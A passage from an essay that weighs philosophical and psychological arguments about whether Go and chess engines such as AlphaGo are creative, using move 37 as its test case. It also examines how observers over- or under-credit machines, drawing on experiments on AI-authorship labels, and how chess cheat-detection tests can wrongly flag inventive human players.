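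Programmers also can't get creative play just by rewarding unconventional moves. De Wulf modified Stockfish to give extra credit for sacrifices and for moves missing from tournament records. In one game that the system accepted as valuable, Black gave away a knight on the second move. A player rated 2000 reviewed the games and found them creative, but complained about the number of sacrifices.

Albert Silver accepts Bushinsky's criteria but argues that engines don't meet them. He says a player has to know what the box is to think outside it. A writer who breaks a rule of grammar on purpose may be creative, but one who has never heard of the rule is just making a mistake. He thinks chess engines are like the second writer, since they choose odd moves without knowing they are odd. He makes an exception for AlphaGo because it contained a model of human play and its search departed from that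 model.

AlphaGo is a weaker exception than it looks because it used its model's 1-in-10,000 estimate only as a prior. The search would have treated the same number the same way if it had come from self-play, and the program does not favor moves that depart from human habits. So although AlphaGo contained the information that the move was unusual, it did not choose the move for that reason. AlphaZero would fail the test because it was trained without human games, although it is stronger and its moves can look just as strange. It is hard to see why training without human games should make a program uncreative.

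### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Margaret Boden's definition of creativity leaves room for different ways of reaching a new idea. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, distinguishes three:

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when Shakespeare describes sleep as someone knitting.
- Exploratory creativity works within an accepted style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space, and finds possibilities that nobody had visited.
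- Transformational creativity changes one of the rules that define the space, so that people can have ideas they could not have had before. Chemists who assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms could not have described benzene until Friedrich von Kekulé suggested that the string might close into a ring.

Boden cites Deep Blue as a program that found new combinations of moves. Move 37 also looks like a combination, since it put a familiar shape, the shoulder hit, on an unfamiliar line. But Boden thinks combination is the hardest kind of creativity for computers in general, because people draw on a lifetime of associations to judge which combinations are worth having. A Go program avoids that difficulty because the rules decide who won.

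Exploration is the easiest kind of creativity to attribute to an engine. An engine searches positions nobody has seen, guided by estimates of which are promising, and sometimes finds a good move in an area that people had ignored. Boden does not treat exploration as a lesser achievement, and writes that scientists and artists, including Mozart, spend most of their time on it.

Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, makes the larger claim that AlphaGo transformed Go. She uses Boden's description of a conceptual space as a disciplined way of thinking that a social group knows and values. Go professionals shared a body of principles, and AlphaGo broke several of them. One proverb calls the second line from the edge "the route to defeat", yet AlphaGo produced a new corner sequence, the giant crawl, with repeated moves along that line. It also regularly left standard corner sequences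 one or more moves before professionals thought they were finished.

Halina is right that the players' space changed, but it is less clear that AlphaGo's did. A search does not adjust the policy network, so after move 37 the network would have given a similar shoulder hit the same tiny probability as before. The program had found an exception to a human habit that its network still reproduced. The professionals, by contrast, revised the principle when they studied the game.

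Training by self-play comes closer to transformation because it changes the network itself. De Wulf mentions that AlphaZero played the French Defence, a common chess opening, for two hours during training and then stopped. Boden finds the best candidates for transformation among programs that can alter their own rules, such as those that imitate biological evolution. But self-play leaves the rules of the game and the aim of winning fixed. Boden reports a similar complaint about BACON, a family of programs that rediscovered laws of physics from old data. Their programmers had told them to look for mathematical relationships, while the original scientists' greatest step may have been to ask whether such relationships existed. She also accepts that there is no sharp line between exploring a space and transforming it, so there may be no firm verdict on AlphaZero.

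### Halina's comparison with animals

Halina mainly asks whether AlphaGo solves problems creatively by the standards psychologists apply to animals. Psychologists give an animal a puzzle that is new to it and look for insight, which they define as a complete solution that appears suddenly, without trial and error. In one experiment, food hung from a perch on a string too long for a raven to pull up in one go. One bird pecked at the string a few times, then pulled up a length, stood on it, and repeated this without a mistake until it had the food.

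Psychologists usually attribute such solutions to two abilities. Mental scenario building means imagining possible actions before trying any of them. Domain-general understanding means knowing about properties, such as rigidity or weight, that matter in many situations. This knowledge helps people overcome functional fixedness, the tendency to see an object only in its usual role. In a classic test, people have to fix a candle to a wall using matches and a box of tacks. Few think of emptying the box and tacking it up as a shelf.

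Halina's argument then goes as follows:

1. Creative problem solving in animals combines mental scenario building with domain-general understanding.
2. AlphaGo's tree search is a form of mental scenario building.
3. AlphaGo has no understanding that extends beyond standard Go.
4. So AlphaGo has one of the two abilities and lacks the other.

AlphaGo's search resembles scenario building in several respects. It evaluates moves without playing them, can abandon a move that turns out badly, and sometimes goes against its network's first recommendation. The search does proceed by trial and error, but on an internal board, and the psychologists' definition is meant to exclude trial and error in the world.

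A raven has to learn how string behaves, and what it learns may be wrong. AlphaGo did not have to learn how a Go board behaves, because its programmers gave it the exact rules. Its simulated board therefore always responds correctly, and only its judgement of the resulting positions can be at fault.

The other difference concerns prior experience. Halina describes a crow called Betty, who became famous in 2002 for bending a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. This looked like a clear case of insight, but researchers later learned that crows of her species make hooked tools in the wild, so Betty may have been following a natural routine. The same doubt applies to engines. KataGo's network may favour the shoulder hit before any search, and if so, its choice resembles Betty's hook. AlphaGo's network gave the move almost no probability, so the program had to find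 it through search. By Halina's standard, AlphaGo may therefore deserve credit for scenario building when KataGo, a stronger program that plays the same move, does not.

The evidence that engines lack general understanding is clearer. In Tibetan Go, a player who occupies all four corner points earns extra points. People who know Go can adjust to this rule, but AlphaGo cannot play the variant successfully, because DeepMind trained it for a single board size and scoring system. AlphaZero can learn several games, but it has to train separately for each one and carries nothing over from one to another.

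One could argue that creativity in one domain is enough, since a composer who cannot cook is still creative. Halina largely agrees, concluding that AlphaGo has some creativity, though unlike an animal's. Its lack of transfer does count against the claim that it understood why move 37 worked. The loop attack on KataGo, a related program, is stronger evidence of the same problem because KataGo fails within ordinary Go.

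### Whether creativity requires intentions

Many philosophers hold that only a being that acts on its own intentions can be creative. Pearson and colleagues call this the intentional agency condition. By intentional agency they mean acting in accordance with goals that one consciously represents and desires. The argument against AlphaGo is short:

1. Only an agent with conscious intentions can be creative.
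2. AlphaGo has no conscious intentions.
3. So AlphaGo is not creative, however good move 37 was.

The condition explains why the spilled paint doesn't count. It also fits some of the ways people talk. Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes think it would be nonsense to call a sunset creative, because no agent was involved in producing it. They add that to call people creative is to praise them, and that praise makes sense only for those who are responsible for what they do. In *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, they give the same explanation for people's reluctance to call AI artworks creative.

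In *What is Creativity?*, Brainard similarly defines creativity as a kind of successful exploration that only agents can achieve and that does not follow a formula. Brainard has also argued that creativity requires curiosity, a motivation to seek knowledge and similar goods. AlphaGo's search gives a bonus to moves it has seldom tried, which looks a little like curiosity, but the bonus only helps it choose the next move. A curious player who had discovered the fifth-line shoulder hit would want to know where else it works. However, a professional playing only for the prize money might find a brilliant move without being curious about anything, and few spectators would stop calling it creative after learning the motive.

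Another common objection is that computers only follow rules. Thomson-Jones (2026), in *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, rejects it in that form because some human artists create by following rules. She argues that creativity in rule-bound production requires agency, and that the rules of generative AI model some functions of agency without producing the real thing. In AlphaGo's case, the distinction between modeling a function and having it applies better to some functions than to others. A program that simulates looking ahead in Go does look ahead. But AlphaGo selects moves with high estimated winning chances, and nothing in its design suggests that it cares about winning.

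*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) argues that systems built on language models can choose their next action but cannot refuse to respond. Similarly, AlphaGo could not decide to play for beauty instead of victory, as a person might in a casual game.

### Gaut's idea of flair

Gaut develops the agency view by requiring a creative process to show what he calls flair. *Can AI Create with Flair?* (Helliwell, 2026) divides flair into four requirements, each of which excludes a kind of case that Gaut thinks uncreative. The last column shows how they apply to move 37.

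| Requirement | Case it excludes | Move 37 |
|---|---|---|
| A relevant purpose | Knocking over paint | Met, if aiming at a win without wanting one is enough |
| Some understanding or skill | Trying every combination mechanically | Skill yes, understanding doubtful |
| Judgement in applying rules | Painting by numbers | Probably met, since no rule dictated the move |
| Ability to evaluate the work | A chimpanzee that paints until a trainer takes the picture away | Met, since AlphaGo estimates the value of positions |

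Gaut called Deep Blue "the epitome of an uncreative way to play chess" because it searched mechanically through huge numbers of positions. Helliwell thinks AlphaGo is harder to dismiss for this reason. AlphaGo cannot examine every continuation, so its networks have to select promising moves and evaluate the resulting positions. But she thinks image generators, which don't rely on this kind of search, are a better case for AI creativity than move 37.

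Gaut denies that computers can be creative mainly because he thinks they cannot understand. He relies on the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, in which a man locked in a room follows instructions for handling Chinese symbols and produces sensible answers without understanding any Chinese. Helliwell replies that the argument remains disputed, partly because the whole system might understand even if the man does not. She also notes that Gaut sometimes requires understanding and sometimes accepts either understanding or skill. If skill is enough, a program could qualify. Gaut describes a skill as an accomplishment that not everyone has and that one can practise and learn. AlphaGo's training through millions of games fits this description reasonably well.

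In the earlier paper *Creativity, Agency, and AI*, Helliwell (2025) questions whether agency must involve intentions. She argues that the reasons for including agency in an account of creativity require only a minimal kind, in which a system acts towards a goal. AlphaGo's search clearly does this, which is enough to distinguish move 37 from spilled paint.

Defenders of the stricter condition can object that even a thermostat acts towards a goal. Minimal agency is common, but a thermostat would still not count as creative because it produces nothing new or surprising. Praise is a bigger problem for Helliwell's proposal. People can admire move 37 as they admire a good bridge, but it is odd to congratulate AlphaGo. Those who think "creative" always involves praise for the maker will therefore find goal-directed search insufficient.

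### Replacing the agency condition

Pearson and colleagues accept that current AI has no conscious intentions, but argue that creativity should not require them. In the first version of their paper, posted in January 2026, they proposed replacing this agency condition with the reliable production of novel and valuable things, but kept it in some specific domains. The revised version drops it altogether and treats signs of intention as one kind of evidence among others.

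Their case starts with how people use the word "creative". Philosophers had defended the condition partly by appealing to this usage, so a change in it weakens their defence. Pearson and colleagues counted the phrases "creative AI", "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer" in two collections of text. In Google's collection of digitised books, "creative AI" rises sharply from about 2017. It also becomes more common in News on the Web, a collection of 23.5 billion words from online newspapers and magazines.

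The counts are weak evidence. Pearson and colleagues admit that some of the passages may deny that AI can be creative or merely report the debate. The phrase "creative AI" can also refer to software for creative work. Writers now discuss AI far more than they used to, so the phrase would have become more common even if opinions had stayed the same. The share of references to AI that describe it as creative would be a better measure. Both charts end in 2022, before chatbots came into wide use. Pearson and colleagues present the counts only as support for a trend they see among researchers, several of whom call AI creative while explicitly denying that it has intentions.

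Pearson and colleagues develop an idea from the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan to explain why accidents still don't count as creative. A guitar tuned to a chord sounds harmonious when someone strums it, and this is no accident, even though the guitar has no intentions. Training tunes a neural network in a similar way. In their view, one good result is not enough, and a system is creative if its internal organisation enables it to produce new, valuable and surprising things repeatedly and not at random.

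We can't observe that ability directly, so they list signs of it, including repeated success, some unpredictability that isn't mere randomness, evidence of intention, the ability to explain one's choices, a design suited to the task, and adaptation to obstacles. None of these signs is necessary. They say people find it easier to call a human creative because we usually know much more about how the human worked.

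On this account, move 37 alone can't establish AlphaGo's creativity, but AlphaGo also produced the giant crawl and a new version of the early 3-3 invasion, and its search adjusts to whatever the opponent plays. It never explained a move, and its collapse after Lee's wedge in game 4 shows that its unusual moves were not reliably good. The overall record still favours crediting it with creativity. The requirement of unpredictability needs some care with engines. An engine that always plays the same move in the same position can still produce new ideas, because nearly every game soon reaches a new position.

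The proposal's weak point is that it relies on how people use the word "creative". If people begin to call AI creative because companies advertise it that way, the change reflects their marketing. Pearson and colleagues recognise this risk and call for more research. The agency condition is also worth keeping for some purposes. For example, judges who award a prize for the most brilliant game of a tournament want to reward a player's own thinking, so they would want to know if the winner had memorised the key move from an engine.

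### Whether the case against AlphaGo also applies to people

Brendan Dixon, a software architect, argues in Mind Matters' *Why AI Appears To Create Things* that AlphaGo showed "no more creative insight than when it played pedestrian moves". His reasoning amounts to this:

1. AlphaGo chose move 37 by the same procedure as its ordinary moves.
2. Its ordinary moves took no creative insight.
3. So move 37 took none either.

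Dixon adds that AlphaGo selected moves only because its training data suggested them, and gives the credit to the DeepMind team. The first claim doesn't fit move 37, which AlphaGo played despite its low prior. The value estimates that guided the search did come from training, but on games the program had played against itself. Crediting the team is more reasonable, since it designed the whole process, though its members did not foresee the move.

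The same formula directs every search, but searches can proceed differently. For an obvious recapture, the simulations mostly confirm the network's first choice, while for AlphaGo's move 37 they overturned it. ChessBase's *Creativity*, which argues that machines cannot be creative, defines creativity as the ability to change one's own previous way of thinking. AlphaGo's search did reverse an initial preference, although only for that position.

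A bigger problem for Dixon is that the argument applies equally to people. Lee Sedol presumably found his wedge at move 78 with the same brain processes he used for routine replies. If a process that produces ordinary moves can't also produce creative ones, he was not creative either. Boden holds that human creativity depends on ordinary abilities, such as memory and association, and is not a special faculty of a few people. On that view, a brilliant move can still be creative when the same process also produces dull ones.

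Critics could say that people differ from engines in how they search. *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, an essay on the 1997 match, reports that IBM played down its own victory by saying that Kasparov had insight and imagination while Deep Blue just cranked out possibilities. But grandmasters calculate too, and engines vary greatly in how much they do. AlphaZero, for instance, examined far fewer positions than Stockfish. If examining more positions makes a player less creative, critics need a reason to draw the line between people and AlphaZero rather than between AlphaZero and Stockfish.

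People also rely on routine more than the contrast suggests. Halina describes how Go players learn proverbs and standard sequences, which help them remember and reason but can make it hard to see alternatives. After the match, Lee said AlphaGo had shown that "moves humans may have thought are creative, were actually conventional". Players also can't always explain their choices. Halina quotes a 1969 remark that people play Go without knowing how they play so well.

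The positions disagree about human moves as well as engine moves, as four cases show:

| Case | Product view | Intentional agency condition | Creative ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's move 37 | Creative | Not creative | Evidence of the ability |
| Lee's move 78 | Depends on what counts as value | Creative | Evidence of the ability |
| A brilliant move caused by a bug | Creative | Not creative | No evidence of the ability |
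| A club player's memorised sacrifice | Not historically new | Intended, but someone else's idea | No evidence of the ability |

Lee's wedge is a difficult case for the product view. Redmond came to believe that it should not have worked, so if value means soundness, the most celebrated human move of the match may not count as creative, while AlphaGo's does. If value means success against the actual opponent, the wedge counts. Lee fully meets the agency condition in either case, because he meant to play the move and knew what he hoped it would do.

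One part of the deflationary argument still holds after the comparison with people. Lee had chosen to become a Go player, knew that the wedge was a desperate attempt to save a losing game, and could talk about it afterwards. AlphaGo did none of this. The difference is real, but it concerns the circumstances of the moves. Someone who uses "creative" only for finding good and unexpected ideas can accept it and still call both players creative.

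## How observers give engines too much credit or too little

People who agree on what creativity means can still misjudge a particular move. They may credit an engine with a quality that the evidence doesn't support, or deny it one that the evidence does support. Chess players also misjudge each other when they wrongly suspect that a person's best moves came from an engine.

### Praise after a win

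A move looks better when its player goes on to win. Lee Sedol's wedge in the fourth game against AlphaGo became famous, although Michael Redmond later decided that it should not have worked. If AlphaGo had answered correctly and won, people might remember the wedge as a desperate gamble. AlphaGo's 4–1 victory makes its own moves look better in the same way. Even Lee, who said that seeing move 37 changed his mind about the program, said so later, when he knew the result.

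A researcher can keep a game's result from influencing how experts judge a move by showing them the position and the move without saying who played it or who won. An engine's evaluation doesn't depend on the result either. A move that keeps a player's winning chances at 58% when every alternative drops them below 50% is as good in a game the player loses by blundering 40 moves later as it would be in a win.

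### One famous move among hundreds

AlphaGo played more than 300 moves in the last three games of the match alone. Move 37 became famous because it was both startling and sound, so we can't infer from it how many of AlphaGo's other startling moves were mistakes.

Suppose two programs each play 10,000 moves, and a human-move model rates 100 of each program's moves as very unlikely. A deep search finds that 90 of the first program's unlikely moves are sound, but only 10 of the second's. A commentator could still fill a highlights reel from either program. To compare them, a researcher would set the threshold for "unlikely" in advance, score every move, and report the share of unlikely moves that are sound. For AlphaGo, the count would have to include the baffling moves it played after Lee's wedge.

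### Seeing intention and insight in the machine

Observers often supply a purpose for behaviour they don't recognise, as Kasparov's advisers may have done when a bug made Deep Blue play a random rook move. The way people present a machine can encourage this. Pennanen, Linkola and colleagues (2025), in *From Product to Producer*, told 60 people that two AI-driven robots had drawn a series of still lifes. In fact the robots were replaying a human artist's drawings from a script, so they contributed no ideas at all. Participants rated the creativity of the drawings in three stages:

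| What participants saw | Average creativity rating |
|---|---|
| The finished drawing | 48.3 |
| The drawing and a video of the lines appearing | 52.8 |
| The drawing, the lines and the robot at work | 58.5 |

Ratings rose by about 10 points, half their standard deviation. The stage explained 18% of the variation that other factors did not account for (partial eta squared 0.18), a large effect by convention. According to Aalto University's *Is AI truly creative?*, participants went through the stages in this order, so some of the rise may come from people warming to the robots during the session. In interviews, some participants interpreted one robot's pauses between drawing commands as thinking.

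Pennanen and colleagues cite AlphaGo's match against Lee as an example of the same kind of staging, because a person placed the program's stones on the board. Descriptions can have a similar effect. In the experiment reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), people who watched a video presenting chatbots as companions credited them with more developed cognitive and emotional capacities than other participants did. Videos presenting them as machines or tools did not change those beliefs. Pearson and colleagues counted how often writers use the phrase "creative AI" and call for research on how far people anthropomorphise AI when they call it creative.

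One way to check whether a claim gives an engine too much credit is to restate it in terms of what the program computed. "AlphaGo wanted influence in the centre" becomes "AlphaGo's search gave this move the most simulations". If the evidence supports only the restated claim, the observer has added the purpose.

Observers can also take their own surprise as evidence of the machine's insight. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews research showing that people treat their feelings as information about whatever produced them. For example, a good mood makes people more satisfied with life in general, unless someone points out what caused the mood. Spectators startled by a move may likewise conclude that something remarkable happened inside the program.

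How much an engine's move surprises observers depends on what they expected. To check a surprising move, one can compare its probability under a human-move model, which measures how surprising it is to people, with its probability under the engine's own prior, which shows whether the search had to override the network's top-ranked move.

### How an AI label changes ratings

People often rate a work lower when they believe a machine made it. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, describes 16 experiments by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans with 27,491 participants in total. Participants read poems and stories, most of them by ChatGPT, and rated their quality, their creativity and how much they enjoyed them. Some were told that an AI had written the text, and others that a person had.

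Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* reports that labeling creative writing as AI-generated lowered its ratings by 6.2% on average. The researchers tried telling people how capable AI is, giving the program a name and a gender, and presenting the work as a collaboration with a person, but none of these reliably prevented the lower ratings. Readers seemed to object mainly that the work was less authentic. The experiments ended in June 2024, and attitudes may have changed since.

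A smaller experiment, Todasco and Cesare's *Know Your Author* (2026), found no reliable penalty for stories labelled as AI-written. Each of the 254 participants received one of two short stories by the AI model Claude, labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written, or unlabelled. The label explained 0.7% of the variation in creativity ratings. On a seven-point scale that combined creativity, originality, enjoyment and willingness to recommend the story, the average was 4.72 with the human label and 4.52 with the AI label.

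The two results are compatible. A 6.2% drop from 4.72 is about 0.29 points, and the standard error of the difference between the two groups was about 0.22, so an experiment of this size would usually miss an effect that small.

The label did change how much work people thought had gone into the story. Readers estimated that the human author had spent 148 minutes on it and the AI 6 minutes. Among readers told that an AI wrote it, those who gave longer estimates also enjoyed the story more. If spectators judge engines similarly, a reply that takes seconds may look effortless because they don't see the millions of training games behind it.

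Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, tested whether authorship labels affect judgments of style. They showed 556 people pairs of passages that retell the same trivial incident in a given style, such as a sonnet or Cockney. In each pair, one passage came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* and the other from the AI model GPT-4. Participants chose the passage that matched the style better. Thirteen language models did the same task. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's passage.

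| Labels | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped, so GPT-4's passage appeared to be human | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Among people, swapping the labels moved the result by 13.7 percentage points, a fairly small effect (Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two percentages, was 0.28, and 0.2 counts as small). Some of it may reflect Queneau's fame, since the human label named him. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with neutral labels, but only on the language models. The models' shift was 34.3 points, so using a language model as the judge does not remove the bias.

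Evidence of a bias against AI-made pictures is mixed. De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, combined earlier studies and concluded that their results vary too much for the bias to be a structural phenomenon. In two experiments with 176 and 381 people, Messingschlager and Appel (2023), in *Mind ascribed to AI and the appreciation of AI-generated art*, found that viewers consistently attributed less agency and experience to an AI artist than to a human one. But labeling the work as made by an AI or a human had no significant overall effect on how much viewers appreciated it.

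None of these experiments used games. In chess or Go, a label probably has less influence on how people judge a move's strength, because anyone can check the strength with an engine, but there is no such check for creativity. Researchers could test the label's effect on judgements of creativity by taking 40 strong and surprising moves, half by engines and half by people, labelling each "engine" or "grandmaster" at random, and asking experienced players to rate how creative the moves are. Any difference in average rating between the two labels would then be the effect of the label.

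### Raising the standard

Observers can also deny engines credit by changing the criteria. Simmons (2023) reports in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* that AlphaGo's victories prompted the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin to study this. They had noticed that people discussing the program kept returning to what AI could not yet do.

Santoro and Monin had about 800 people read an article on advances in AI or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rate how essential 20 traits are to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to traits that machines seem to lack, such as personality, morality and relationships. They did not give lower ratings to traits that people share with AI, such as using logic. Creativity was not among the traits, so the experiment shows only that people adjust their idea of what is distinctively human when machines improve.

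Deep Junior's bishop sacrifice against Kasparov is a clearer example from chess, because it met a standard that people had thought no machine could meet. Critics can still have good reasons to adopt a new standard, since meeting the old one may show less than they expected. Many people would have taken superhuman play as proof that a program understands Go, until the loop attack on KataGo showed that it wasn't.

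Critics can avoid unfairness by writing down their standard for creativity before the machine is tested and applying any later standard to people too. For example, a critic who now insists that creative players must be able to explain their moves would have to exclude human masters who cannot always do so.

### When a person plays too well

People tend to believe that a human made the art they love. Chen and colleagues analysed an online test in which more than 11,000 people judged whether each of 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-made, was made by a human. The 9,152 who also judged their own favourite were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made when it was their favourite. The gap was similar for AI-made and human-made favourites, so the AI lost credit for pictures that people loved.

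Respondents named their favourite after judging all the pictures, so some may have chosen from those they already believed were human. The pattern also held in an experiment where 230 people rated poems before guessing who wrote them. Each extra point in a poem's rating, on a seven-point scale, went with an 11.5-point rise in the chance of guessing a human author.

Chess engines are much stronger than any person, so an opponent who plays superbly may look like someone copying an engine's moves. According to *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, human-move models help cheat-detection systems flag games "too strong to be human".

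A simplified test works as follows. For each position, a human-move model gives the probability p that an honest player of the same rating would choose the engine's favourite move. If the player chose that move m times, the score is

z = (m − Σp) / √(Σp(1 − p))

The numerator is the number of extra matches, and the denominator is the size of a typical chance variation. If the test covers 200 positions and p is 0.5 in each, an honest player should match the engine about 100 times, give or take 7. A player who matches it 125 times has a z of 3.5, which an honest player would reach about once in 5,000 tests.

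Suppose half of all cheats reach a certain score on a cheating test, but only about 1 in 5,000 honest players do. If a site tests 100,000 players, of whom 100 cheat, it would flag 50 cheats and about 20 honest players, so more than a quarter of its accusations would be wrong. A score like this can justify a closer look at a player, but isn't enough for a ban.

The result also depends on whether p is right. If a site's model ignored the clock, it would underrate players with plenty of time and overrate those in time trouble. Careful players would then look suspiciously good, and some cheating in time trouble would look normal.

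The time a player takes over each move is separate evidence about whether a person or an engine is choosing the moves. People in the Dziwniel and Lu test moved in 1.2 seconds on average when they had less than 5% of their time left. Someone who copies moves from an engine may need the same few seconds for an obvious recapture as for a hard decision.

Honest players also learn from engines, and a memorised opening can match an engine's moves exactly. A fair test for cheating would leave out the opening and use a model trained on recent games.

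### Why inventive players look suspicious

An inventive player is especially likely to fail a test like this, because strong moves that few people find count most heavily as evidence of cheating. In the invented position from the earlier sections, the model gives the quiet rook move a probability of 2%. If someone using an engine would choose it 90% of the time, playing the move multiplies the odds that the player is cheating by 0.90/0.02 = 45. If one player in 1,000 cheats, the probability that this player is cheating rises from 0.1% to about 4%.

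If the same player finds a second move of this kind, the conclusion depends on why the model's figure was 2%:

| Assumption about honest players at this rating | Chance that an honest player finds both moves | Probability that this player cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Every player finds such a move 2% of the time | 0.04% | 67% |
| 2% of players find such moves every time | 2% | 4% |

Under the second assumption, after the first move we already know that the player is either a cheat or one of the gifted few, so the second move adds almost no evidence. A test that treats each move as an independent 2% chance would probably label an honest player a cheat.

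Investigators can learn more by comparing the player's games with their earlier ones, although a young player who is improving quickly will still stand out. They can also test the player under supervision, where someone with real ability should still find good moves.

Removing suspected cheats from the training data, as Jason Carlson had good reason to do for *Matilda*, may add to the problem. If a site has wrongly banned an inventive player, that player's games are removed too, and a model trained on the remaining games will give slightly lower probabilities to similar moves by the next inventive player.

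### "Brilliant" labels on chess sites

Some chess sites also praise moves automatically. Zaidi and Guerzhoy report that, as of January 2024, Chess.com classified "good piece sacrifices" as brilliant. They object that this rule misses many other kinds of brilliant move and may include some that are not brilliant. Even if few people would find the quiet rook move, it would not qualify because it gives nothing up, while a sacrifice that every club player knows might qualify. If "good" means good in an engine's evaluation, the rule would also exclude an unsound sacrifice that no human opponent could refute at the board.

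These labels probably influence what players admire, although the experiments on AI labels do not test this. Players who repeatedly see "brilliant" beside their sacrifices may associate brilliance with giving up pieces and overlook quiet moves. If they later annotate games, they may reserve double exclamation marks for sacrifices, and a classifier trained on those marks to predict human taste would learn the site's rule instead. A site could reduce this risk by asking users to pick the best move of the game before showing its labels. It could also use a human-move model to estimate how many players would have found each move, and show users the result.

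### Who else deserves credit

Many people contribute to a work made with AI, and the way someone describes the AI affects how much credit each contributor gets. In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait generated by a neural network, for $432,500. All the money went to Obvious, the art collective that selected and printed the image. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) point out in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* that nothing went to the artist Robbie Barrat, whose code Obvious had apparently reused with light changes, or to the researchers who had invented the method.

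Epstein and colleagues had people read about a similar artwork and divide responsibility and money among those involved. One version described the AI as a tool that an artist used, and the other described it as an artist in its own right. Participants who read the second version gave more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. In both versions, the people whose work had trained the system received the least.

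AlphaGo's policy network learned from the games of mostly amateur players. Their claim to credit for move 37 is unusual, because the network had learned from their games that people almost never play it, and this steered the search away from the move. But their games also helped AlphaGo find sensible moves in the rest of the match, and without those games the position might never have arisen. AlphaZero learned from no human games, so nobody has this kind of claim to its moves.

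DeepMind's researchers have a stronger claim because they designed the search that tried such an unlikely move, though they did not foresee it.

The players who explained the move also deserve credit. Fan Hui described what it achieved, and other professionals worked out when a fifth-line shoulder hit is reasonable. AlphaGo played the move in one position, and their explanations allowed others to learn and use it. Explaining a move or concept can be difficult, and the researchers who taught AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters could not yet put them into words.

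How observers divide credit may also depend on whether they like the result. *Spectrum of creative agencies in AI-based art* (Loivaranta, Hautala and Lundman, 2025) examined 39 newspaper articles on AI art. Favourable reviews often focused on the human artist and treated the AI as a tool, while unfavourable ones tended to blame the AI. Kasparov similarly suspected in 1997 that a person was behind one of Deep Blue's best moves.

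Observers can check their judgments by dividing credit for successes and blame for failures in the same way. Anyone who credits DeepMind's team with move 37 should also hold the team responsible for AlphaGo's collapse after Lee's wedge.
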